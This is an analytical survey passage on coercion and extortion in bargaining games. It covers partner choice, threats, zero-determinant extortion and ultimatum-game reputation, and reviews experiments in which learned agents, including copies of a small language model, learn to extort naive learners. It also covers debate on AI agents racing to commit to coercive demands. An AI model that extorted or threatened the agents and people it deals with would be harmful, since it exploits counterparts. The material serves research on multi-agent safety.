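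Partner choice can also directly help the coercer. Suppose three agents in ten give in to a demand for 8. A coercer that meets agents at random averages 2.4 per meeting, well below 5, but one that can choose its counterparts and see who has given in before earns 8 every time. Under the rules of the 2019 experiment, which had no refusals and no limit on games, every coercer in the population could choose the same agent known to give in, and that agent would gain 2 from each of them.

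Before retaliation spread in that experiment, defectors similarly learned to pick recent cooperators and exploit them. In one population that Anastassacos and colleagues examined at episode 7,500, an unconditional defector was still among the two most successful agents, and they attributed its success to better partner selection. The short record limited the defectors, because a tit-for-tat player that had just cooperated looked the same as an unconditional cooperator. A record of accepted shares would be more useful to a coercer, since an agent that accepted 2 yesterday may well accept 2 today.

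### When a target should leave

A target that can find someone else has a better choice than refusing and getting nothing. Suppose a fraction f of the alternatives split evenly, the rest also demand 8, and switching costs c. Staying yields 2. Leaving yields 5 with probability f and 2 otherwise, minus the cost of switching, which comes to

5f + 2(1 − f) − c = 2 + 3f − c.

The target should leave when 3f > c. If half the alternatives are fair, it should leave whenever switching costs less than 1.5, and if a tenth are, only when switching costs less than 0.3. The condition is the same if the target can keep searching until it finds a fair partner, because it then needs 1/f searches and ends up with 5 − c/f on average, which exceeds 2 when 3f > c.

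For a demand of d, with the unfair alternatives demanding the same, the condition becomes (d − 5)f > c. A target will therefore put up with any demand up to 5 + c/f. With half the alternatives fair and a switching cost of 1, it puts up with demands as high as 7. The possibility of leaving caps what a coercer can take, and a coercer that knows the cap can stay just below it. (Here the demands elsewhere are given. Equilibrium theories of outside options let them adjust too.)

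A record raises f by letting targets see in advance which partners split evenly, so they don't have to search at random. As long as a fair partner is available, f is effectively 1, and a target facing a demand for 8 should leave at any switching cost below 3. The record has to show how partners divide the gains, because one that shows only whether they kept their agreements doesn't raise f.

Even a perfect record is not enough to restrain a coercive bargainer if switching partners is slow. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) simulated 500 individuals who met in pairs to produce and divide a resource. One member of each pair set the split by an inherited rule. The other knew the split beforehand and could accept it or leave with nothing and search for another partner. Individuals with more resources left more offspring, and every population began with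 individuals who offered nothing and accepted anything.

When partnerships lasted a long time and new partners were quick to find, offers rose until two equally productive partners divided the resource evenly. When finding a partner took a long time compared with the length of a partnership, offers stayed very low throughout the simulation. The record was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how much an individual lost by turning a partner down. These individuals evolved and did not learn, but each one's offers stayed fixed for life, so these offers are fairly similar to inflexible demands.

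### When fair partners run out

The fraction f depends on what other bargainers do. Suppose switching costs 1 and half of the bargainers are fair. Then 3f is 1.5, which is more than the cost of switching, so targets leave and coercers lose deals. If the fair share drops to a fifth, 3f is only 0.6 and targets stay. Coercion then goes unpunished, and the remaining fair bargainers have a reason to start demanding 8. The same population, with the same record and switching cost, could settle into either pattern.

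Fair partners can also all be occupied, which never happened in the 2019 experiment. Suppose that 100 buyers each want one deal and that each seller can make only one. If 50 sellers are fair and 50 demand 8, the fair sellers are taken first, and the other 50 buyers must accept 2 or get nothing. If they accept, every coercive seller earns 8 and every fair one earns 5, even though every buyer would have preferred a fair one. The coercive sellers would do worse on average only if there were more than 80 of them for those 50 buyers.

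Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, found a related limit in a simulation of animals that exploit patches of resources together. Each of 100 individuals could see how cooperative the occupants of every patch had been and could move for free. When patches suited two individuals best, cooperation evolved only if there were at least 50 patches, enough for everyone to pair off. With fewer, every patch was already crowded, so its occupants gained nothing by looking cooperative to attract others. Having many potential partners therefore hindered cooperation when patches were scarce. The simulation concerned how much individuals contributed, not how they divided the gains, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a bargainer that controls something scarce and never lacks counterparts.

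### Threats that follow the target

An inflexible demander cannot harm a target that walks away, but a threatener may still be able to. Suppose the threatener carries out the earlier threat to destroy 4 units of the target's other property, losing 1 unit itself. The target then loses 6 units by refusing a demand for 8, instead of 2.

A target that leaves a threatener can end up worse off than one that gives in, even if it is certain to find a fair partner and loses nothing by switching. It gets 5 from the new partner, but if the threatener can still inflict a harm of 4, it is left with 1, compared with 2 for giving in. If the threatener inflicts a harm h on those who leave and can reach them with probability r, leaving is better only when 3f > c + rh, where f is the probability of finding a fair partner and c is the loss from switching. With a harm of 4, a certain fair partner and no switching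 loss, the threatener must be able to reach fewer than three in four of those who leave.

A threatener gains 8 from each target who gives in and loses 1 on each who resists. If a fraction a give in, it averages 9a − 1, which is less than a fair dealer's 5 when a is under two thirds. Threatening therefore does worse than fair dealing when more than a third of targets resist, just as defecting does when more than a third of partners retaliate. This gives the hopeful view some support, but resisting lowers each target's payoff by 6, while retaliating raises each partner's by 1.

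All this assumes that the threatener has something to gain from voluntary partners. Otherwise, a bad reputation cannot hurt it. A criminal who locks up a company's files, for example, would lose nothing if companies resolved to avoid him, because he does not need them to choose him.

A target may still refuse to protect its own reputation. Suppose would-be coercers offer an even split to any agent they hear has refused before. The target then gains 3 in every later meeting, so it recovers what it lost by refusing an inflexible demand for 8 after one such meeting, and what it lost by refusing the threat above after two. If the threatener can destroy 40 units, the target loses 42 by refusing and needs fourteen meetings to recover. The child who won't hand over lunch money in *The Commitment Races problem* refuses for the same reason. Kokotajlo thought that stakes are usually low enough for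 reputation to outweigh them, but that some threats are too severe. He added that an AI might doubt that there are other powerful agents around who would bully it if it showed weakness, and so have little reason to protect its reputation.

### Who gains from a refusal

Refusing builds an agent's reputation only if coercers can see who refused. If they know only how often their demands fail, the benefit of a refusal goes to whoever they meet next.

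Suppose the agent with 100 potential partners from the first section drops its commitment to 8 as soon as it earns less than a fair dealer would. That takes 38 refusals, which lose the refusers 76 in total, and each later round in which the agent splits evenly gives the 100 partners 300 more between them. The partners as a group clearly do better if 38 of them refuse. But each partner who refuses loses 2 however many others refuse, and its refusal changes the outcome only if exactly 37 others refuse. Each partner would therefore prefer that 38 others refuse while it accepts the 2.

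Biologists call this the second-order free-rider problem. In the usual version, free riders benefit from a group effort without contributing, and some members give something up to punish them. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes two remedies, each with a drawback. Cooperators can withdraw, which prevents exploitation but loses the gains from working together. They can also punish, but cooperators who leave the punishing to others do better and gradually replace the punishers.

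Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, showed that a third remedy avoids the difficulty. In their model, group members first decide whether to contribute to a joint project and then, over many periods, decide whether to help a member in need. "Shunners" contribute and help only members in good standing, so someone who failed to contribute never gets help. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. A shunner who turns away a free rider avoids losing 1 and stays in good standing, so shunners do better than members who help everyone. In one of the paper's examples, with groups of 100 and about twenty periods of mutual aid, staying in good standing is worth roughly 18, while contributing lowers a member's payoff by 5.

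Shunning works against defectors because an agent gets a higher payoff by not helping them. But dealing with a coercive bargainer brings in 2, so an agent that shuns one loses that payoff. One possible fix is to give agents a bad reputation for accepting coercive demands. Refusing could then be the better choice if other agents stopped offering fair deals to anyone who had accepted a demand for 8, and those deals were worth more than 2. Dasgupta and Musolesi tried something similar by awarding points for punishing defectors, although the points alone were not enough in their populations.

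Two results from Panchanathan and Boyd's model suggest caution about that repair. First, the condition for stability does not include the joint project's benefit to the group, so shunning can enforce any behaviour that costs less than good standing is worth, including behaviour that harms the group. A population could shun everyone who turns down an offer of 2, and so keep the 80–20 custom from Valković's example. Second, rare shunners cannot spread through a population that practises mutual aid but ignores the joint project, unless like individuals meet each other very often. The majority sees them denying help to members it considers in good standing, and stops helping them. A few agents who refuse to deal with anyone that has given in to a coercer would probably look to everyone else like agents that turn down good deals.

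The free-rider problem is easiest to see with ransoms. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* studies a game among several firms over many periods, in which a firm that pays to recover its data encourages further attacks on itself and on the others. According to the study, a government could correct this with taxes or subsidies, without a complete ban on paying, if attackers do not adjust their behaviour. If they do, their response may leave victims more inclined to pay, and a ban may be the only remedy. Populations of learned agents usually have no authority that could impose a ban, so the refusals would have to come from the agents' own policies.

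### Agents that will not be exploited

Some writers on AI expect capable agents to have such policies anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written on decision theory, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races only happen between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. If someone demanded $6 out of $10 from him and he thought $5 was fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander would then average a little less than $5, so demanding $6 would gain nothing over asking for $5, however early the demander had committed to it. For a demand of 8, the probability is just under 5/8, about the same as the 62.5 percent in the penalty condition, but here a single target imposes the whole penalty alone.

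Kokotajlo agreed that an agent like Yudkowsky's would handle the problem well. His argument was about consequentialists in his narrow sense, and that agent isn't one, because it sometimes refuses a deal that would leave it better off. He was less sure that the AI systems people build would reason this way, particularly early in their development.

In a later comment he described a possible defence in more detail. An agent could maximize its expected payoff subject to a near-absolute rule against letting itself be exploited, with a built-in detector that flags any plan that would break the rule. The detector might have blind spots that a clever opponent could find, and it might block deals worth making. Still, he expected most realistic agents to have some such defence, since evolution and culture have given humans many. Committing to bully is very attractive to an agent that is confident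 of meeting only consequentialists, but among agents with defences it wastes resources, starts fights and may lead others to join forces against the bully.

Another participant objected that the defence deters a bully who notices it and adjusts, but agents in the commitment race bind themselves before they know what they will face. Such an agent can reason that compromising would weaken its bargaining power and adopt a rigid rule against accepting fair splits. When it meets an agent that refuses to be exploited, neither gives way. Kokotajlo replied that exploitation must benefit the exploiter, so an agent that never gives in to threats cannot be exploited by them. It can still be harmed, and he accepted that becoming unexploitable might not be worthwhile if enough bullies were already committed.

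The payoffs determine how many counterparts must respond to a reputation for resisting before resistance is worthwhile. Suppose every counterpart would demand 8 from an agent known to give in, and a fraction s of them would offer an even split to an agent known to resist. The others demand 8 regardless. Giving in always yields 2, while always refusing yields 5s on average, which is better when s is above 40 percent. Yudkowsky's policy does better than always refusing against counterparts that don't adjust, because it accepts their demand five times in eight and averages 1.25. It beats giving in when s is above 20 percent. The table adds the corresponding figures for the threat to destroy 4 units, which becomes unprofitable if the target gives in slightly less than two thirds of the time.

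| Share of counterparts that must adjust | If the agent always refuses | If it refuses just often enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inflexible demand for 8 | 40% | 20% |
| Demand for 8 backed by the threat | 67% | 40% |

The two sides ended up closer than they began. The critic granted that commitments to harm others at one's own expense should be rare, since they suit only agents with extreme values and little to lose. Kokotajlo granted that the incentive to commit early applies as much to defensive commitments as to coercive ones. He suspected that various asymmetries favour fairness, but he was far from confident that they are strong enough to solve the problem, and said that if he were, he would not still be working on it.

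They did not settle whether training would produce such defences. Anthony DiGiovanni, an AI safety researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that it would in an important class of cases. He thinks selection favours agents whose visible dispositions lead others to treat them better. If counterparts commit themselves before they can observe an agent's policy of holding to a fair demand, the policy cannot change what they do, so selection does not favour it. A learner that refuses in that position gets 0 instead of 2 without deterring its counterpart, which has already made its demand.

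## Extortion learned inside the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An agent that demands 8 out of 10 tells its target what giving in means. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can take most of the gains without stating any terms, by answering each round according to a fixed rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such a rule can hold one player's gain at a chosen multiple of the other's, whatever the other does. They called these strategies extortionate. The victim maximizes its own payoff by cooperating in every round.

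### A rule that fixes the split

The extorter cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous round. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the extorter wants its gain to be three times the victim's, where a player's gain is its payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection. After each round, the extorter subtracts three times the victim's gain from its own and divides the result by 26. It adds this number to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected, to get its probability of cooperating in the next round.

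| Last round | Extorter's gain | Victim's gain | Extorter's gain minus three times victim's | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game the extorter's cooperation rate settles, so these upward and downward moves must average zero. Each move is a fixed fraction of the number in the fourth column, so that column also averages zero, and the extorter's average gain is exactly three times the victim's. Press and Dyson prove the same result by making a determinant equal zero, which is why game theorists call these strategies zero-determinant.

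If the victim always cooperates, the extorter switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The extorter then averages 3.73 per round and the victim 1.91, which are gains of 2.73 and 0.91 over the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

The victim cannot improve on this. If it cooperates at random in half the rounds, the extorter cooperates in only 29 percent of them, and the extorter earns 2.56 while the victim earns 1.52. If the victim always defects, both earn 1, which lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 and the extorter's by 2.73. Press and Dyson also prove that a player who remembers many rounds gets no advantage over one who remembers a single round. In effect, the extorter offers the victim a quarter of the gains, and the victim loses that share if it refuses.

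Press and Dyson draw the same comparison with the ultimatum game, but only for a victim who thinks the extorter might change its strategy. If the extorter's rule is fixed, they write, the victim gains nothing by resisting. They also simulated a victim that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score against a fivefold extorter. The victim ended up cooperating fully in every run, earning 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. As the multiple grows, the victim's best payoff falls towards 1, giving it less reason to cooperate, and the extorter's payoff never exceeds 4.33.

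### What a record of cooperation shows

Many of the records used in the experiments with defectors would make an agent that cooperates 64 percent of the time look mostly cooperative. A record of its last move would show cooperation that often, and a record of its last three rounds, as in *CoopEval*, would show unbroken cooperation 46 percent of the time. Dasgupta and Musolesi's public score would rise by 7 points and fall by 4 every 11 rounds.

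A fair player can easily have the same record. If a tit-for-tat player meets two partners who always cooperate and one who always defects, over long games it cooperates about 67 percent of the time, yet earns almost exactly what each partner earns. Cooperation rates barely distinguish this player from the extorter, but the split of the gains does so clearly, since the extorter took three quarters in every game.

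Extortion is hardest to spot in an extorter's record when the victim always cooperates. Against a victim who cooperates half the time, the extorter's 29 percent cooperation rate would look bad on any record. A full transcript contains evidence of extortion, but a reader would have to look for it. The extorter defects after 2 in 13 rounds of mutual cooperation, which could pass for occasional error. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that these strategies are defined by an exact algebraic relation between probabilities, and that a short record gives only rough estimates of those probabilities.

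### How learners find extortion

A naive learner is an ordinary reinforcement learner, which treats its opponent's strategy as fixed. Opponent shaping trains an agent to exploit the fact that its opponent learns. The agent picks its actions partly for their effect on what the opponent will do after the opponent's next update.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treated each complete game as a single move in a larger game. The agent saw both players' strategies from the last game and chose its own for the next, while the opponent made one learning update between games. The agent's reward was its total over 100 games, and it had no information about how the opponent learned. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Against a naive learner, the shaping agent averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14.

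The shaping agent played tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperated enough, then alternated between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. The naive learner improved in small steps and never caught up, so it did worse than if it had always defected, an outcome that a fixed extortion rule cannot produce. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with an opponent that could see the agent's next strategy and work out a best response, the agent learned, without being programmed to, a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71.

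Language models can also learn to extort. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One copy, the naive learner, was retrained after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw running totals of past outcomes and was retrained only after five games, on its total payoff. When two naive learners played each other, they ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. When the shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10.

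Unlike the threefold extorter, this shaper would have had a terrible reputation. Payoffs that lopsided mean it defected against a cooperating partner in nearly every round, and any record of its moves would have shown this. Its behaviour in Chicken was closer to a coercive commitment. Early in training it nearly stopped swerving and the opponent learned to swerve instead, which left the shaper with 2.98 and the opponent with 1.01. Without a shaper, either player might come out ahead. The experiment used one small model choosing between single-word actions, so it is little evidence of how a stronger model would fare, or of what would change if the victim could complain.

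Shaping does not always hurt the other side. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained Shaper, a single network that carries its memory from one game to the next, in settings where cooperating takes a series of actions. In a coin-collecting game, Shaper earned 4.63 and its naive opponent −3.35. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, however, Shaper earned 22.4 and its naive opponent 21.5, while naive learners playing each other earned between 5.6 and 7. Shaper had led its opponent out of mutual defection and taken only slightly more than half of their combined reward.

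### When two extorters meet

If two players both follow the threefold rule, each one's gain must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so they end up with 1 each. Extorters do badly in evolving populations partly because they become common enough to meet each other. Two extorters can escape this outcome if both keep learning.

Lu and colleagues first trained their agents against naive learners, then gradually paired them with each other. The agents ended up playing mostly tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain that an extortionate strategy rewards the other side for cooperating more. When two extorters each learn from the rewards the other offers, both cooperate more, until neither takes a larger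 share.

Meulemans and colleagues found that the behavior of learning-aware agents depends on which other agents are in the group. In a mixed group, they extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. In a group made up only of learning-aware agents, everyone defected. None of these agents updated during the long series of games over which the others observed them, so none could find out that its conduct affected what a partner later learned. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with Lu and colleagues' learning rule, the whole mixed group ended up defecting.

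Two extorters can also do badly against each other. LOLA, an earlier shaping method, works out how the opponent's next few learning steps will respond to the agent's strategy. Two LOLA agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they looked a few steps ahead, but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues showed that this was because both were trying to extort. LOLA agents did worse in Chicken, where a crash gave each driver −100. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a LOLA agent usually drove straight after a single update, expecting the opponent to adapt, and two of them together averaged −85.96. This closely resembles Kokotajlo's commitment race. Order also mattered, as Lu and colleagues' own agent lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87, when it had to start from a random strategy, but won 0.5 to −1.5 when it could also choose its opening strategy.

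An agent whose training has finished can still be extorted if it adapts during the game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks against a wide range of randomly generated opponents. The networks learned to recognise an opponent from its play and adjust to it within a game of 100 rounds, without changing their parameters. Language models adapt to their context in a similar way. The researchers then froze one of these networks and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1. The extorter earned about 0.9 with one learning method and about 1.25 with another, so extortion paid more than mutual cooperation with only one of the two methods.

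When two such extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. With one method they kept cooperating, but with the other, less stable method, some pairs later returned to defecting. Agents that trained from the start against a mixture of random opponents and other learners cooperated under both methods.

One variation complicates the case for reputation, because it shows that better information about opponents does not always make learners more cooperative. Weis and colleagues gave the agents a description of each opponent in advance, either the exact strategy of a fixed opponent or a flag for another learner. The agents ended up defecting against each other. Because they knew whom they faced, they had no need to learn to work it out from play and adapt. That adaptation had made them open to extortion, and the resulting mutual pressure had produced cooperation. However,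 the description isn't a record of past conduct, and agents that could use it to choose partners might behave differently.

In all these experiments, only an opponent that could shape an extorter in return restrained it. No agent had a public record or could choose its partners, and agents that extorted naive learners faced no penalty.

### People who face an extorter

People are harder to exploit than naive learners, at least for a while. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what they were playing. Some programs were extortionate, including one that used a threefold rule. Others were "generous", designed to reward cooperation but not to earn more than the other player.

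The two extorters earned more than the people they faced but less than the generous programs, averaging €0.19 and €0.21 per round against about €0.24 for each generous program. The students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with extorters and 68 percent with generous programs, although both kinds of program made cooperation profitable. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that a student who cut their cooperation rate by 10 percent reduced a strong extorter's average payoff by 2.9 cents per round and their own by 1.1 cents, a ratio of 2.6, which is close to the 3 that the rule implies. Here, victims penalized coercion by withholding cooperation, even though this reduced their own earnings.

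That willingness has limits. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew and played 500 rounds, the threefold extorter averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. In the last 60 of those rounds the extorter averaged 3.13, more than mutual cooperation would have earned. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs did about equally well. When students did not know, the generous program did better at either length.

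In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the long experiment, students facing the extorter cooperated in 68 percent of rounds and earned 1.70, while the extorter cooperated in 44 percent. Students facing the generous program earned 2.75. Reinforcement learners resemble the students in this long condition more than those in the short one, since they have many rounds to learn in and no sense of fairness unless training has given them one. Human resistance in shorter games is therefore weak evidence that learned agents would resist.

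Human extorters have trouble too. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts only break down cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) got people to extort by promising some of them an extra €10 for finishing at least 10 percent ahead of their partner. Victims often defected in protest, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. They earned more than generous players in the other games only because of the bonus.

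Becks and Milinski also asked players afterwards whether they would play with the same partner again, from 1 for "very much" to 7 for "not at all". Players gave generous partners an average of 2.0. They gave extorters 5.1 when only the extorter could win the bonus, but 3.5, close to neutral, when both players were competing for it. So victims may want to avoid an extorter, but they seem to mind less when they were trying to do the same thing. These were questionnaire answers, and players did not have to act on them.

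### Extorters who choose their partners

In another experiment, only the stronger side could act on such a preference. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, had one "double player" play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two others at once. In some groups a third partner waited, earning nothing, and every ten rounds the double player could swap one of the active partners for the one waiting.

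The power to replace partners led many double players to extort them. By the researchers' criteria, 13 of 29 did so, compared with 1 of 17 in groups without replacement. Extorters earned 27.1 cents per game and other double players with the same power earned 22.1, while the extorters' partners earned only 16.1. Double players were much more likely to drop a partner who cooperated half the time or less (51 percent) than one who cooperated more often (17 percent). Partners who resisted were soon sidelined. Everyone in the group could see every decision, but players could not use this information to switch partners.

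None of these experiments, with people or with learned agents, let the victim leave for another partner. In the worked example, a victim earning 1.91 per round from a threefold extorter would earn 3 from a tit-for-tat partner, so leaving would gain it 1.09 per round if such a partner were available.

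## What ultimatum-game experiments with learned agents show

An extorter profits because its partner does best by giving in. In the ultimatum game, a responder known for refusing low offers can make a higher offer the proposer's best choice. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) worked out how such a reputation could spread through a population in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*. Their players evolve and do not learn individually, but researchers have since tested parts of the argument on learned agents.

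### How a record of acceptances raises offers

Each player in the model has two numbers, the offer it makes as proposer and the lowest offer it accepts as responder, and is equally likely to play either role. A simplified version allows only two offers, both below half the pie, such as 2 and 4 out of 10. The three strategies that matter are then "low", which offers 2 and accepts 2; "soft", which offers 4 but accepts 2; and "firm", which offers 4 and refuses 2.

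Without information about responders, proposers treat them all alike. With some information, a proposer who normally offers 4 offers a little less on average to a responder who is likely to accept 2. The table gives each strategy's total from one game in each role, first without information and then with information that lowers this offer by 1 on average.

| | Against low | Against soft | Against firm |
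|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10, then 10 | 12, then 11 | 4, then 3 |
| Soft | 8, then 9 | 10, then 10 | 10, then 9 |
| Firm | 6, then 7 | 10, then 11 | 10, then 10 |

Without information, soft and firm players earn the same as long as nobody makes low offers, so their numbers drift at random. Once soft players happen to be common, players who make low offers earn 12 to their 10 and spread, and eventually everyone offers 2 and accepts 2.

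With information, a soft player earns 1 less than a firm one against either soft or firm opponents. This stops the drift, because being willing to accept 2 now lowers a player's earnings even where nobody offers 2. Low players can still persist if there are enough of them, since firm players lose deals with them. But without soft players, firm players take over from a starting share of just over 30 percent, compared with 40 percent without information. Nowak and colleagues point out that even a very small reduction in soft players' earnings stops the drift, and that random disturbances then favour the firm strategy in the long run.

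In the full version, players can choose any offer and any acceptance threshold. A proposer offers its usual amount or the lowest amount it knows the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. A responder who accepts 2 gains 2 now, but each later proposer who hears about it and would have offered 4 offers 2 instead. Refusing therefore earns more if more than one such proposer would hear about the acceptance. Fair offers evolve when proposers have this information, whereas without it the population ends up making and accepting offers close to zero.

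This record describes only responders, so nobody in the model finds out which proposers have made low offers. Reputation restrains proposers by making responders less flexible. A harsh proposer never gets a bad reputation and loses only the deals that firm responders refuse.

### Why the reward for firmness stops at the usual offer

A player keeps its threshold for life, so a known threshold works much like a visible commitment. The threshold could in principle be greedy, but the simplified game rules that out because even the higher offer is below half. The full game allows greedy thresholds. Its only limit is that a player may not demand more as responder than it keeps as proposer, so a player may insist on 8 in both roles.

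Responders gain nothing by demanding more than proposers usually offer, because the proposers' rule never raises an offer above that amount. It only lowers offers to responders who have accepted little. If proposers usually offer 5, a responder who holds out for 5 gets it, and one who holds out for 8 gets nothing, even if proposers know about the demand. Reputation rewards only defensive firmness here because of how the researchers wrote the rule. A proposer who wanted to keep as much as possible would offer 8 to a responder known to refuse less and keep 2, so with such proposers the same record would reward greedy demands.

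Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, objected that proposers would tend to avoid responders known for high thresholds, so those responders might lose the chance to play at all. Nowak and colleagues' model leaves this out because it pairs players at random. If proposers could choose, a responder holding out for 8 would have to find a proposer with no better option. Responders holding out for 5 would face less risk, but a proposer could still prefer someone who accepts 2, so partner choice would weaken defensive firmness too.

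De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014) object in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* that reputation may help agents find out what to play but gives them no reason to prefer high offers, because any shared strategy yields half the pie on average. With a pie of 10, if everyone offers and accepts 2, each player gets 8 as proposer and 2 as responder, which averages 5. The average is the same if everyone offers and accepts 5.

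The table above partly supports this objection. Low players paired with each other earn 10 from two games, as do firm players paired with each other, and either population can persist. But a strategy spreads by doing better than its rivals while the population is still changing, and information makes it easier for a population to adopt the firm strategy and harder to abandon it. The objection also assumes that agents play both roles equally often. If some always propose and others always respond, the strategy the population settles on matters a great deal to each agent.

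### Agents that never move from 4.5

De Jong and colleagues also tested reputation on learners. Each agent had a single number, from 0 to 10, that was both its offer and the least it would accept. It tried its current number and a random variation, then moved towards whichever had earned more. If both failed, a proposer raised its number and a responder lowered its own. Agents played with their neighbours in a network where a few agents had many links and most had few.

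Some agents were fixed, always offering 4.5 and refusing anything less. Half of the learners started near 4.5 and half near zero. In one version the network stayed the same, and in another a responder could cut its link to a proposer whose offer fell short of the responder's demand. The chance of cutting the link was the gap between demand and offer divided by 10, so a responder who demanded 4.5 and was offered nothing would leave 45 percent of the time. It then linked to one of that proposer's other neighbours. The table shows the results for 200 agents, averaged over 50 runs. The average strategies include the fixed agents.

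| Share of fixed agents | Average strategy, fixed links | Average strategy, links can change | Deals reached, fixed links | Deals reached, links can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 63% | 62% |
| 30% | 2.64 | 4.45 | 57% | 87% |
| 50% | 4.17 | 4.47 | 70% | 91% |
| 80% | 4.47 | 4.49 | 88% | 97% |

When links could not change and 30 percent of agents were fixed agents, who always offered 4.5, the learners' offers averaged only about 1.8. When agents could change their links, the learners' offers rose almost to 4.5, and in populations of 100 even ten fixed agents were enough to produce this rise. In those populations, learners formed links with the few agents who offered 4.5, and one agent ended up linked to 70 others.

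So a firm minority can set the terms for everybody if agents can leave bad partners. This result has two limits. First, without fixed agents the learners sank to zero whether or not they could leave. The researchers attribute this to the learning method, which adapts downward more easily than upward, so the learners were weak responders partly by design. Second, one number served for both roles, so an agent that insisted on 8 would also have offered 8, and the design cannot represent a bargainer who demands a lot and gives little.

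Reputation had no measurable effect on the strategies agents settled on or the number of deals they reached. After each game the responder could pass on what the proposer had offered, and this news travelled up to five steps through a second network. Agents used it to prefer generous neighbours or to cut links before meeting a stingy one, and cutting links became about twice as common. Strategies and deals stayed the same mainly because little of the news was useful. Even among 50 agents, only about a quarter of it concerned a neighbour of the agent that received it, and agents had so few neighbours that they would soon have met the stingy ones anyway. The news recorded what proposers offered, whereas the model by Nowak and colleagues records what responders accept, so the null result does not test their mechanism.

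Letting agents decline games worked less well. Agents agreed to play only with partners who seemed at least as generous as themselves, though a declined game still had a 10 percent chance of going ahead. About half of the games never took place. Agents refused partners who differed from them, so neither side learned from the other. De Jong and colleagues observe that declining is itself a social dilemma, much like the second-order free-rider problem.

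### Q-learners that settle on half without a reputation

Two learners who play each other repeatedly can arrive at an even split without a public record. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two Q-learners repeatedly played the game, taking turns as proposer. They divided a pie of 10, and both the offer and the lowest acceptable offer could be 3, 5 or 8. Each player saw only the last round's offer and threshold. The researchers began measuring after the pairs had played 100 million rounds.

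With a low learning rate (0.1) and a heavy weight on future rewards (0.9), the pair usually ended with offers and thresholds of 5. Otherwise both settled on 3. Pairs first abandoned combinations that led to failed deals. A responder who was getting 3 then sometimes tried refusing it. If the proposer raised the offer to 5, the new split lasted. If not, the responder went back to accepting 3. Once either pattern had formed, it rarely changed.

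Comparing the payoffs from accepting and holding out explains much of this. Suppose a responder gets 3 per round and could get 5 per round after refusing for k rounds. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before it, accepting is worth 3/(1 − γ) and holding out is worth 5γᵏ/(1 − γ), so holding out pays when γᵏ is above 0.6. Up to four refusals are therefore worthwhile at γ = 0.9, and none are at γ = 0.1. With γ still at 0.9, up to fifteen refusals are worthwhile if the low offer is 1, but even one gains nothing if it is 4.5.

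The simulations follow the same order. When the low offer was 1, almost all pairs split evenly. At 2.5 about 80 percent did, and at 4.5 even splits and low offers were about equally common. On average across the different low offers, the learners rejected offers below 2 about 80 percent of the time and usually accepted offers of 4.5 to 5.

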